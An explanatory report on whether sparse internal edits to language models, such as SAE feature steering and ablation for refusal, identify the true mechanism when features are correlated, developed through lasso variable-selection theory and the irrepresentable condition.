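# Do sparse internal edits find the right mechanism when features are correlated?

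## What a sparse internal edit is, and what it would mean to find the right mechanism

A sparse internal edit is a small change made inside a language model while it runs. It is called sparse because it changes only a few of the things it could have changed. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and anyone with full access to the model can overwrite some of them and see how the output changes. Researchers do this to make models refuse dangerous requests, to reduce toxic text, or to find out which part of a model does what.

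Many methods for finding edits reward sparsity, partly because a short list of changes looks like an explanation. Statisticians know that when several candidate causes are correlated, a search for a short list may return either the real cause or another candidate correlated with it.

### Activations, features and two kinds of edit

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. In the usual design, the transformer, the model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) analyzes Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model in which the list has 2,048 entries and passes through 28 layers.

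*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across many entries whose strength varies with some concept. In this report, a feature is a direction or a single unit, treated as one variable. The survey's definition is stricter, and requires that changing the feature also changes the related behaviour. The looser definition is more useful here because that effect is still in doubt when someone proposes an edit.

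Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply many candidates. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary. Its training rewards accuracy and discourages using many directions at once. The SAE in Kazei's experiments has a dictionary of 32,768 directions and approximates each activation vector with 50 of them. It captured only about half of the variation in the activations Kazei studied, so the dictionary missed much of what the model was doing.

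In a small example, the activations are a list of two numbers and the SAE's dictionary has two features, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0.6, 0.8). On some prompt the activations are (5, 4). The SAE rewrites them as 2 units of A plus 5 units of B, since 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).

Steering adds a multiple of a direction. For example, adding 3 more units of A turns (5, 4) into (8, 4). Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Removing B subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves (2, 0). In both cases, the later layers compute from the edited list, and the model's learned parameters don't change. Both edits are sparse because each changes one feature, even though the ablation changed every number in the list.

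### Why people want edits to be small

The most practical reason to make edits sparse is to limit side effects. *LinEAS* (2025), a method for learning edits that reduce toxic output among other things, is based on the intuition that one should steer as few activations as necessary and leave the rest of the model alone. The edited model's general-ability scores improved as the edits changed fewer activations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Editing a whole block of activations moves helpful and harmful directions together, while a finer edit can leave out the harmful ones.

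Small edits are also easier to interpret. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) calculated that a separate steering vector at every layer and position of GPT2-XL, an older model, takes 1,459,200 numbers for a prompt of 19 word pieces. They replaced each vector with a single multiplier, which reduced the count to 912, and then penalised the multipliers to push many of them close to zero. A reviewer can go through a dozen remaining multipliers and ask what each does, which would be impractical with a million numbers.

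Researchers also hope to identify the cause of a model's decision from a short list of neurons. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) tries to find the smallest number of neurons responsible for a decision by looking for the sparsest intervention.

There are good reasons for this hope. With 100 varied prompts and a dictionary of 32,768 features, an edit that may use every feature has far more adjustable strengths than there are prompts. Some combination will nearly always produce the wanted outputs, so success is almost no evidence that the edit found the right mechanism. An edit with one feature has only one strength to set, so if it gives the right result on all 100 prompts, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. A search through pairs of features is more likely to find one that works by chance, since there are about 537 million pairs, but using more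 prompts offsets this. And if the premise behind SAEs is right, and a model uses only a few of its features on any one input, then the true mechanism should involve only a few features. Regression also has theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a preference for few variables finds the true ones.

More prompts cannot separate the real cause from a feature that accompanies it in every prompt collected. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about SAEs in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Several different sparse dictionaries can score about equally well, so sparsity is a useful bias but does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right variables.

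### Harmful intent and alarming vocabulary

Suppose a model has one feature that is active when a request is meant to cause harm, and another that is active when a request contains words like "bomb" or "kill". These features are correlated because both are active in most collections of dangerous requests and neither is active in most collections of ordinary ones. They still represent different things. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains the word "kill" but only asks how to stop a computer program, while a polite request for help getting into a neighbour's email is meant to cause harm but contains no such words.

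There is evidence that real models contain something like each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, computed the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Shifting a harmless instruction's activations in that direction made models refuse it, and also made them answer that it could cause harm. For vocabulary, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated harm word to the end of each of 130 prompts that eight models had all been willing to answer. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

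The two are also easy to confuse in practice. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted simple classifiers to activations to detect malicious requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same sources, but accuracy fell sharply on other collections, in one case from 99.4% to 0.5%. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, and typical phrasing misled them too. Although these classifiers were detectors, an edit fitted to the same kind of data faces the same risk.

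A toy model illustrates the problem. Its refusal score is the sum of the two features, and it refuses a request when the score is 3 or more. Before any edit, it answers every request, including harmful ones. An engineer considers two edits, one for each feature, that add 2 units to the feature whenever it is active. The fitting data contain only the first two kinds of request in the table.

| Request | Intent | Vocabulary | Score before | Score after boosting intent | Score after boosting vocabulary |
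|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, plain words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The two edits are equally sparse and strong, and they score identically on the two kinds of prompts used for fitting. Ten thousand more prompts of those kinds would not distinguish between them. On the other two kinds, the edit that boosts intent gets both right, while the edit that boosts vocabulary gets both wrong.

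By mechanism people mean the features through which the model produces a behaviour across the range of inputs that matter, so which feature counts depends on the behaviour and the inputs. Intent and vocabulary both contribute to the refusal score, as the word-insertion results suggest they do in real models, so both belong to the mechanism of refusing in general. If the behaviour is refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, over all four rows, only intent qualifies. Vocabulary is then a proxy feature, meaning that it tracks the mechanism on the fitting prompts but not on others. A claim to have found "the mechanism" should therefore specify both the behaviour and the inputs. Even then the claim may be too strong. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of it.

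The vocabulary feature is an awkward proxy because pushing it has an effect, whereas other proxies are inert. Kazei studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines because it does not know the answer. One SAE feature, associated with apologies, was active on 97% of those refusals, but pushing along its direction produced no apologetic openings. Pushing a neighbouring feature turned the first word into a typical refusal opening on 30 of 30 questions that the model had been getting wrong. Only about a third of the resulting answers were refusals, so even this feature controls the opening more than the outcome. Pushing each feature in turn quickly reveals an inert proxy, but it reveals that alarming vocabulary is a proxy only if the prompts vary vocabulary and intent separately.

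### Four things people mean by "the edit works"

When someone reports that an edit works, they may be claiming any of the following:

- The edit changes the behaviour on the prompts that it was fitted to.
- The edit acts on the mechanism, which makes it a faithful edit.
- The benefit persists on inputs unlike the fitting prompts, which makes it a robust edit.
- The edit leaves other behaviour alone.

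The literature uses these words inconsistently. Stoehr and colleagues, for instance, call an edit faithful when it leaves the probabilities of unrelated words alone. That is the last item on the list, and it doesn't test whether the edit found the right mechanism. Success on the fitting prompts is the easiest of the four to show, but an edit can succeed there and still fail any of the others.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates faithfulness. They tested a refusal direction as well as their harmfulness direction, and pushing along either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so both edits succeed if judged by refusals alone. They then appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. With the harmfulness edit, the models switched to answering yes, whereas with the refusal edit they generally kept answering no, even though they refused the same instruction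 when it came without the question. The refusal direction can fairly be called a good mechanism for refusing. But a fix meant to make a model treat dangerous requests as dangerous has missed its target if it only makes the model produce the words of a refusal.

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which intervening on the direction that seemed to carry a known feature changed the behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it changed the behaviour in the same way, so the behavioural result could not distinguish the two. Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful intervention on refusal shows that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the place is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect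 will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying).

A sparse edit can be far from robust to new prompts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, selected a few sites inside a 4-billion-parameter model and fitted edits there to shift its answers to multiple-choice questions. On new questions, the original edit recovered about 2% of the wanted change, while edits at the same sites with refitted strengths recovered about 99%. The refitting used the wanted answers to the new questions, which a deployed fix would not have, so 2% is the relevant figure for a safety engineer. That figure doesn't show that the sites were wrong, because an edit can act in the right place with a strength or direction that suits only the old prompts. Conversely, an edit to a proxy can keep working as long as new prompts keep the old correlation.

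Sparsity does not guarantee that other behaviour stays unchanged either. Zhang also fitted multiple-choice edits with at most eight components. Two of the three selection methods reached their target in every run, provided that the steering directions came from the test question itself. Zhang then measured how far the edits shifted the model's next-word probabilities on 32 other prompts, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, with a limit of 0.001. The average shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, over a hundred times the limit. Edits for refusal came closest to meeting the limit, but they missed their own target in every run. Zhang did not penalise side effects when fitting these edits, and a procedure that did might do better.

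### What the lasso does, in words

The lasso is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from many candidate variables. It gives each variable a weight and looks for weights that predict well, but it also penalizes their total size. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and the variables with nonzero weights are the ones the lasso selects. Stoehr and colleagues put the same kind of penalty on their multipliers and note that the lasso is built on it. For an edit, the candidate variables are features, the weights are how strongly the edit pushes each feature, and the outcome is the wanted change on each prompt.

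In the toy model, both edits raised the score of the harmful fitting prompt by 2. Adding two units of intent produces that rise, as does adding two units of vocabulary or one of each. All three edits have the same lasso penalty, so the lasso doesn't favor any of them. If a unit of vocabulary moved the score by 1.25 instead of 1, the same rise would take only 1.6 units of vocabulary. That edit would have the smallest penalty, so the lasso would keep vocabulary and drop intent. The calculation doesn't account for which feature will still be right when someone makes a harmful request politely.

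## When the lasso finds the true variables and when correlation defeats it

Nothing in the toy model made the lasso select intent over vocabulary, and a small difference in scale was enough to make it select vocabulary. Statisticians have worked out when this happens in general. They assume that an outcome y is a weighted sum of a few of p candidate variables, plus random noise, and that an analyst has n observations of the outcome and every candidate. The lasso succeeds at support recovery if it gives non-zero weights to exactly the true variables, meaning those in the sum. A variable here is a column of numbers, whatever it may later represent in an edit.

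### The objective and the rules its solution obeys

The lasso chooses coefficients b₁ to bₚ that minimize

(1/2n) × Σ (y − b₁x₁ − … − bₚxₚ)² + k × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

The sum Σ runs over the n observations, and the analyst chooses the penalty k. With k = 0, this is ordinary least squares. As k grows, the coefficients shrink overall, and past some value of k they are all zero.

Suppose that every variable has mean zero, and call the part of y that the fit leaves unexplained the residual. Raising bⱼ slightly lowers the squared-error term at a rate equal to the covariance between xⱼ and the residual, which is the average of their product. It also changes the penalty term at rate k. At the minimum no small change can help, so two rules hold:

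- If bⱼ is not zero, the covariance between xⱼ and the residual is exactly k in size and has the same sign as bⱼ.
- If bⱼ is zero, that covariance is at most k in size.

The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero because a variable stays out of the model until its covariance with the residual reaches k. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this with ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. The lasso's push toward zero stays constant as a coefficient shrinks, whereas ridge's push weakens in proportion to the coefficient's size, so the variable stays in the model.

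Every variable the lasso selects still has covariance k with the residual, so the lasso always leaves part of that variable's effect unexplained. This unexplained part can lead the lasso to select wrong variables too.

### The irrepresentable condition

In the best possible case, there is unlimited data and no noise. If the lasso has found the right variables with the right signs, the residual is then a sum of the true variables, each multiplied by its shortfall, which is its true coefficient minus its lasso coefficient. C is the covariance matrix of all the variables. C(true, true) contains the covariances among the true variables, and C(irrelevant, true) contains those between the irrelevant variables and the true ones.

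The covariances of the true variables with the residual are C(true, true) × shortfall. By the rule for non-zero coefficients, these equal k × signs, where "signs" lists +1 or −1 for each true coefficient. Solving for the shortfall gives

shortfall = k × C(true, true)⁻¹ × signs

The covariances of the irrelevant variables with the same residual are C(irrelevant, true) × shortfall, which is k × C(irrelevant, true) × C(true, true)⁻¹ × signs. By the rule for zero coefficients, none of these may exceed k in size. Dividing by k leaves a requirement on each irrelevant variable:

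| C(irrelevant, true) × C(true, true)⁻¹ × signs | < 1

This is the irrepresentable condition. The derivation gives "at most 1", and the exact boundary is a technicality. The condition doesn't depend on the penalty, so tuning k can't help when the condition fails.

C(irrelevant, true) × C(true, true)⁻¹ is the list of coefficients from a regression of the irrelevant variable on the true ones. The condition adds these up after multiplying each by the sign of the matching true coefficient. If the total exceeds 1, one unit of coefficient on the irrelevant variable can replace more than one unit on the true variables, which reduces the lasso penalty because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The analyst doesn't know the true signs in advance, so a cautious check would require the absolute values of the regression coefficients to sum to less than 1.

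Two groups found the condition independently. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, called it neighbourhood stability. They proved that when the value exceeds 1 for some irrelevant variable, the chance that the lasso selects only true variables falls to zero as data accumulate, for the range of penalties they studied. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave it its usual name, the irrepresentable condition. They proved that the lasso succeeds in the long run if the value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. For a fixed number of variables, they also proved that success requires a value below 1, even if someone who knows the true variables picks the best penalty for each dataset. Their theorems also require the lasso to get the signs right, which is slightly more than support recovery. Wainwright (2006),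 in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, then worked out the exact version with noise and the number of observations needed.

The tie in the toy model corresponds to a value of exactly 1, and changing the scale raised that value to 1.25. Zhao and Yu show that with a single true variable and all variables scaled to equal variance, the condition holds for any correlation short of perfect. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend this scaling because the answer otherwise depends on the units of measurement.

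### Three variables, worked in full

With two true variables, equal scaling is no longer enough. Zhao and Yu's own example shows this. Let x₁, x₂ and e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂

The variance of x₃ is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, so all three candidates have the same scale. x₃ has a correlation of 2/3 with each true variable but does not affect y. Since x₁ and x₂ are independent, C(true, true) is the identity matrix, and the quantity in the condition is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails.

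With unlimited data and no noise, the lasso's solution at each penalty is as follows.

| Penalty k | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 2 − 3k | 3 − 3k | 3k |
| 2/3 to 7/3 | 0 | (7 − 3k)/5 | (12 − 3k)/5 |
| 7/3 to 10/3 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 − k |
| Above 10/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, the residual is 3k·x₁ + 3k·x₂ − 3k·x₃. Its covariance with x₁ is 3k − 2k = k, its covariance with x₂ is the same, and its covariance with x₃ is 2k + 2k − 3k = k. The row's three coefficients are positive and all three covariances equal k, as the rule requires.

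No row contains x₁ and x₂ without x₃. As the penalty falls from a high value, x₃ enters first because its covariance with y is 10/3, compared with 3 for x₂ and 2 for x₁. It then stays in at every smaller positive penalty. An analyst who insists on the shortest possible list gets x₃ alone.

Even a tiny penalty doesn't remove x₃, which has no effect, because including it reduces the sum of the coefficients. One unit of x₃ can replace two-thirds of a unit of x₁ and two-thirds of a unit of x₂, which cuts the sum by 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, but it also adds some of the random part e to the fit. Swapping in t units of x₃ lowers the penalty by kt/3 and raises the squared error by t²/18. However small k is, the increase in error is smaller than the reduction in penalty when t is small enough, so some swapping always lowers the total. The total is lowest at t = 3k, which is the coefficient of x₃ in the first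 row.

If y = −2x₁ + 3x₂ instead, the value of the condition becomes −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and the lasso recovers the true pair at every penalty k between 0 and 2, with coefficients −2 + k, 3 − k and 0. x₃ can no longer stand in for the pair because it rises with both true variables, while y falls as x₁ rises. Zhao and Yu got the same results when they ran both versions with 1,000 noisy observations. x₃ entered the model first and stayed when both coefficients were positive, but a suitable penalty left it out when the signs were opposite.

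The three candidates have the same correlations in both versions. Correlations alone therefore don't determine whether the lasso will succeed, unless they are low enough to be safe for every combination of signs. Zhao and Yu show that with q true variables, it is enough for every correlation to be below 1/(2q − 1), which is 1/3 for two true variables and about 0.05 for ten.

Weak correlations with several true variables can together make the lasso select an irrelevant one. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) extends the example to any number s of independent true variables with positive coefficients, plus one irrelevant variable that has correlation a with each of them. The lasso wrongly includes the irrelevant variable when a exceeds 1/s. With ten true variables, a correlation of 0.11 with each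 is enough, even though the ten together then explain only about 12% of the irrelevant variable's variance.

Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices to measure how often the condition holds. With 16 variables, 2 of them true, 94% of the matrices satisfied it. With 256 variables, the share was 19.5% when 32 were true, and none of 1,000 matrices satisfied it when 64 were true. Correlations among real features may differ from those in random matrices, so these rates don't predict whether a particular dictionary meets the condition, but they do suggest that nobody should assume it by default.

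In another simulation, with 32 variables and 5 true ones, Zhao and Yu measured how the lasso's success rate depends on the condition's value. The success rate fell most steeply around 1, as the theory predicts. Below about 0.8, the lasso nearly always gave the right answer at some penalty, and above about 1.3 it almost never did.

### A good fit from the wrong variable

The wrong answer in the three-variable example predicts well. The variance of y is 4 + 9 = 13. Least squares on x₃ alone gives a coefficient of 10/3 and explains (10/3)² ≈ 11.1 of that variance, or 85%. The figure would be the same on fresh data from the same distribution, so a standard held-out test would not reveal the error.

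Suppose instead that in the new data x₃ keeps its variance but is independent of x₁ and x₂. The mean squared error of the same formula is now 13 + 11.1 = 24.1, whereas predicting zero every time would give an error of 13. The formula now does worse than predicting zero, although x₃ previously explained 85% of the variance in y and y still depends on x₁ and x₂ in the same way.

The lasso's own coefficients would give a smaller error after the change, at most 14, because shrinkage keeps the coefficient of x₃ at or below 1 wherever x₃ is alone in the model. But analysts often use the lasso only to choose variables and then refit them without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, which returns the coefficient to 10/3. At low penalties, where all three variables are in the model, the mean squared error is 3k² while the correlation holds and 27k² after it ends.

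An exact search over subsets, which doesn't use the absolute-value penalty, makes the same mistake as the lasso when limited to one variable, but not when allowed two. Among single variables, x₁ explains 4 of the 13, x₂ explains 9 and x₃ explains 11.1, so the search picks x₃. Among pairs, it picks the true variables, x₁ and x₂, which together explain all 13, compared with 12.2 for x₂ and x₃ and 11.2 for x₁ and x₃. As Hesterberg and colleagues point out, the best pair need not contain the best single variable. A greedy search that adds one variable at a time and never removes any would start with x₃ and keep it.

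So a budget of one variable is too small for this problem, whatever the search method. With the right budget, exact search beats the lasso, but it quickly becomes impossible to run. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 features from a dictionary of 16,384, and the practical reason for using the lasso is that it avoids searching through them all.

### Why prediction needs weaker conditions than selection

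*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) distinguishes predicting future observations from learning which variables matter, two aims that people tend to confuse. The lasso has much better guarantees for prediction than for identifying the right variables.

The reason is that, again without noise, the true coefficients predict perfectly, so the lasso's objective at those coefficients is k times the sum of their absolute values. The lasso's solution minimizes the objective, so its value there can't be higher. Half the solution's mean squared error is therefore at most k times that sum, however correlated the variables are. In the three-variable example, the bound on the mean squared error is 10k, and for penalties below 2/3 the actual error is 3k². Both go to zero as k does, even though the lasso never drops x₃.

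The analyst can't make k arbitrarily small, because a small penalty lets the model fit noise. The usable penalty shrinks roughly like √(log p / n), where log is the natural logarithm, and the error bound shrinks with it. *Assumptionless consistency of the Lasso* (2013) similarly shows that prediction error goes to zero if the limit on the coefficients is well chosen and n is much larger than log p.

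According to *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015), the known bound on the lasso's prediction error shrinks like 1/√n in general, and faster if the correlations among the variables satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, this condition rules out combinations of the variables that put most of their weight on a few of them and nearly cancel out. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) uses a weaker condition of the same type, the compatibility condition, and contrasts it with the irrepresentable condition, which is essentially necessary for selecting the right variables. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) adds that the irrepresentable condition implies the compatibility condition, so when the lasso can be relied on to select correctly, it also predicts well, though the reverse doesn't hold.

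| Goal | What it requires of the correlations | Three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error that shrinks slowly with more data | Nothing | Satisfied |
| Prediction error that shrinks quickly | No near-cancellation among the relevant combinations of variables | Satisfied, but one combination retains only 0.057 of the variance it would have if the variables were independent |
| Exactly the true variables | The irrepresentable condition | Fails, with a value of 4/3 |

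The right variable is hardest to identify when two variables are nearly interchangeable, which is also when giving weight to the wrong one barely increases prediction error. The prediction guarantees also assume that the correlations stay as they were in the fitting data, so they don't cover the case in which x₃ stops being correlated with the other variables.

Analysts often choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and keeping the penalty that best predicts the rest, but this can make selection worse. Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied a very easy case in which all variables are independent except for one correlated pair, and the task is to find the only variable related to one member of that pair. With the best-predicting penalty, the chance of selecting the wrong set goes to 1 as the data and the number of variables grow. A larger penalty selects the right variable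 but shrinks its coefficient, which hurts prediction, so the best-predicting penalty is small enough to admit many noise variables.

### What survives when the condition fails

The lasso's output can still be useful when the irrepresentable condition fails. In *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, Meinshausen and Yu (2009) replaced that condition with a weaker one called incoherent design, which roughly requires that no small group of variables is too close to redundant. They proved that, under this condition and with a suitable penalty, the lasso's coefficients approach the true ones as data accumulate. In the most favourable version of the result, the sum of squared coefficient errors is at most a constant times σ² × s × log p / n, where s is the number of true variables and σ² is the noise variance.

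If the coefficients are nearly right, the lasso selects every true variable with a large enough coefficient, and any false variable it selects has a small coefficient. In the favourable case, the number of selected variables is also of the same order as the number of true ones. An analyst can therefore run the lasso and then drop the small coefficients. Meinshausen and Yu proved that this two-step procedure recovers the true variables if their coefficients are large enough.

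The three-variable example behaves this way. At k = 0.1 the coefficients are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so any cut-off between 0.3 and 1.7 leaves the true pair. At k = 0.5 they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and no cut-off separates the true pair from the third variable. The method needs a light penalty followed by pruning, but someone who wants a sparse answer is likely to start with a heavy penalty. Javanmard and Montanari analyze a related procedure that refits the selected variables by least squares before pruning. In their example, with s true variables, it tolerates correlations up to nearly 1/√s instead of 1/s. For ten true variables, that is about 0.32 instead of 0.1.

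Meinshausen and Yu's condition also marks a limit on any analysis of the same data. If two different sets of coefficients are equally sparse and give identical predictions on every observation, the data provide no way to choose between them. The fitting prompts likewise provided no way to choose between the intent and vocabulary features. The x₃ problem is much milder, because x₃ contains a little of e, which is enough for a better procedure to rule x₃ out.

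### Coefficients large enough to detect

Even when correlation is low, the lasso finds a true variable only if its coefficient is large enough that the penalty doesn't shrink it to zero. In the sign-flipped example, x₁ has a coefficient of −2 and drops out of the solution once the penalty reaches 2.

Without noise, the analyst could lower the penalty until every true variable appeared. With noise, each irrelevant variable covaries with the noise by chance, and the penalty must exceed the largest of these covariances to exclude them all. For p variables of variance 1, the largest is about σ × √(2 log p / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of observations. With 16,384 candidates and 194 observations, this is about 0.32σ. The lasso would miss a true coefficient of 0.3σ at any penalty high enough to exclude the irrelevant variables.

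According to Javanmard and Montanari, Wainwright's analysis implies that the lasso can find the true variables when their coefficients are of order σ × √(log p / n) and the correlations are favourable. They add that no method can reliably detect coefficients much below σ/√n, so the lasso's threshold is above this limit by only a factor of about √(log p). Halving the smallest detectable coefficient takes about four times the data.

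### Enough observations

Wainwright also found how many observations the lasso needs when the variables are independent and normally distributed. For large problems, success depends on whether n exceeds

2s × log(p − s) + s + 1

For 10 true variables among 16,384 candidates, the leading term is 194 and the whole expression is 205. Doubling the number of true variables roughly doubles the number of observations required, while doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14.

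Independent variables need so many observations because, in a finite sample, even they have small chance correlations, and the irrepresentable condition applies to these as well. Wainwright's argument is roughly that, for each irrelevant variable, the value of the condition is a sum of s chance correlations with random signs, which behaves like a normal random number with variance s/(n − s − 1). Across the p − s irrelevant variables, the largest value is about √(2 log(p − s) × s/(n − s − 1)), and requiring this to be below 1 gives the formula above. Fan and Lv describe the same danger: with far more variables than observations, a few unrelated variables can together imitate a true one by chance and take its place.

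The formula describes a limit for very large problems, and meeting it exactly does not guarantee that the lasso finds the true variables. By the same rough calculation, with 205 observations, 10 true variables and 16,384 candidates, the lasso would select at least one false variable about one time in six, even without noise. Correlation between the variables also increases the number of observations required. In Wainwright's sufficient number of observations, the leading term is divided by the square of the margin by which the condition holds. If the largest value of the condition is 0.5 instead of 0, the margin halves and the leading term at least quadruples, to at least 776 observations in the example with 10 true variables.

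### False variables early on the path

As the penalty comes down, the lasso often selects false variables before it has selected all the true ones, even under conditions that look ideal. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed this in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had a true coefficient of 4, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal was strong enough that ranking the variables by ordinary least squares would put all 200 true ones on top. In 100 runs of the lasso, the first false variable entered after an average of about 32 true ones, and by the time the last true variable entered, an average of 15% of the selected variables were false.

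This is consistent with Wainwright's result. With 200 true variables among 1,000, his formula requires about 2,875 observations, and Su and colleagues had about a third of that. They also describe the failure and prove that stronger signals don't prevent it. When the number of true variables is a fixed fraction of all variables, and the number of observations grows in proportion, there is a minimum share of false discoveries for each share of true variables found. This minimum is the same with and without noise, and no choice of penalty gets below it.

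Su and colleagues trace the problem to shrinkage. Each selected true variable leaves part of its effect in the residual. With many true variables, these leftovers add up to "shrinkage noise", and some irrelevant variables will correlate with it by chance. Larger true coefficients don't help, because the penalties at which the true variables enter rise in proportion, and the leftovers rise too. The rough calculation from the previous section gives nearly the right numbers here. The variance is 200/809, so about 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant variables should exceed the limit. That adds about 35 false variables to the 200 true ones, or about 15% of all the variables selected.

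Zhao and Yu had also attributed failures under correlation to shrinkage, with the wrong variable making up for the over-shrinkage of the right ones. If shrinkage is the cause, a penalty that only counts variables should avoid the problem, because it is the same for a large coefficient as for a small one. Su and colleagues proved that, in their setting, this penalty separates true variables from false ones almost perfectly when the signals are strong enough and there are fewer true variables than observations. However, using it requires the same exact subset search as before, which would take infeasibly long to run.

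The lasso does better on very sparse problems. With 1,000 variables, 1,000 observations and only a handful of very strong true variables, Su and colleagues found that all the true ones entered first. But the lasso already made mistakes with 18 true variables among 1,000 and 250 observations. With noise, an average of 13.4% of the selected variables were false by the time all the true ones had entered. Even without noise, the lasso perfectly separated the true variables from the false ones in only 75% of runs. The 250 observations are just above the leading term of Wainwright's formula, 248, but below the full formula's 267, so the later terms are worth keeping for problems of this size.

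Those results are for independent variables. Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021) studied correlated ones in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*, running more than 28 million fits on problems with 500 variables. They compared the lasso with four alternatives, including the elastic net, which tends to give correlated variables similar coefficients, and tried five ways of choosing the penalty. Every combination involved a tradeoff between selecting false variables and missing true ones. Accuracy also fell beyond some point as the noise rose, the smallest true coefficient shrank, or other sets of variables became closer substitutes for the true set. With only 23 true variables, all the methods were reasonably robust to these changes, but they had at least 1,000 observations for 500 candidates. Someone choosing among 16,384 features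 with a few hundred prompts has far fewer observations than candidates.

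## Writing the search for an edit as a lasso problem

Searching for an edit with the lasso requires an effect matrix, a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature. Each entry is the change in the model's output from a unit edit of that feature on that prompt. An engineer can then search for a sparse edit with the same calculation that finds a sparse regression, though some of the assumptions behind the regression theorems become doubtful.

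### Building the effect matrix

The engineer first chooses a single-number output, called the score here. For refusal, the score could be the log-probability of a refusal opening minus that of a compliant one.

The next step is to compute the gradient on each prompt. The gradient is a list that gives, for each activation at the chosen layer, how fast the score rises as that activation rises. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, produces the whole list. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use it to define the effects of both kinds of edit:

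- For steering, multiply each number in the feature's direction by the matching number in the gradient, and add up the products.
- For ablation, multiply that sum by minus the feature's activation, because ablation subtracts that many units of the direction.

In the two-feature dictionary from earlier, a prompt had activations (5, 4), which the SAE rewrote as 2 units of A plus 5 units of B. If the gradient on that prompt is (0.5, 1), the prompt's row in the effect matrix is as follows.

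| Feature | Direction | Activation | Steering entry | Ablation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.1 | −5.5 |

An edit is then a list of strengths, b₁ to bₚ, that stay the same on every prompt. For ablation, a strength of 1 removes the feature's whole contribution and 0.5 removes half. If eᵢⱼ is the entry for prompt i and feature j, and yᵢ is the wanted change on prompt i, the engineer minimizes

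(1/2n) × Σ (yᵢ − b₁eᵢ₁ − … − bₚeᵢₚ)² + k × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

This is the lasso objective with effects in place of variables, except that the columns keep their means. Regression can subtract the means because the intercept absorbs them, but an edit has no intercept. If steering a feature raises the score by 1 on every prompt, that rise is the feature's entire effect, and subtracting the mean would erase it. Average products of columns therefore replace covariances, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Two features that each raise the score by about the same amount on every prompt thus count as strongly correlated, even if the small variations in their effects are unrelated.

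### Correlated effects and correlated firing

The irrepresentable condition now depends on correlations between columns of effects, which can differ completely from how often features are active together. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two activations always have the same value and the score is defined as the second one. The activations are perfectly correlated and predict the score equally well. But steering the first changes nothing, so its column is all zeros, while the second has a column of ones, and the lasso can easily distinguish them.

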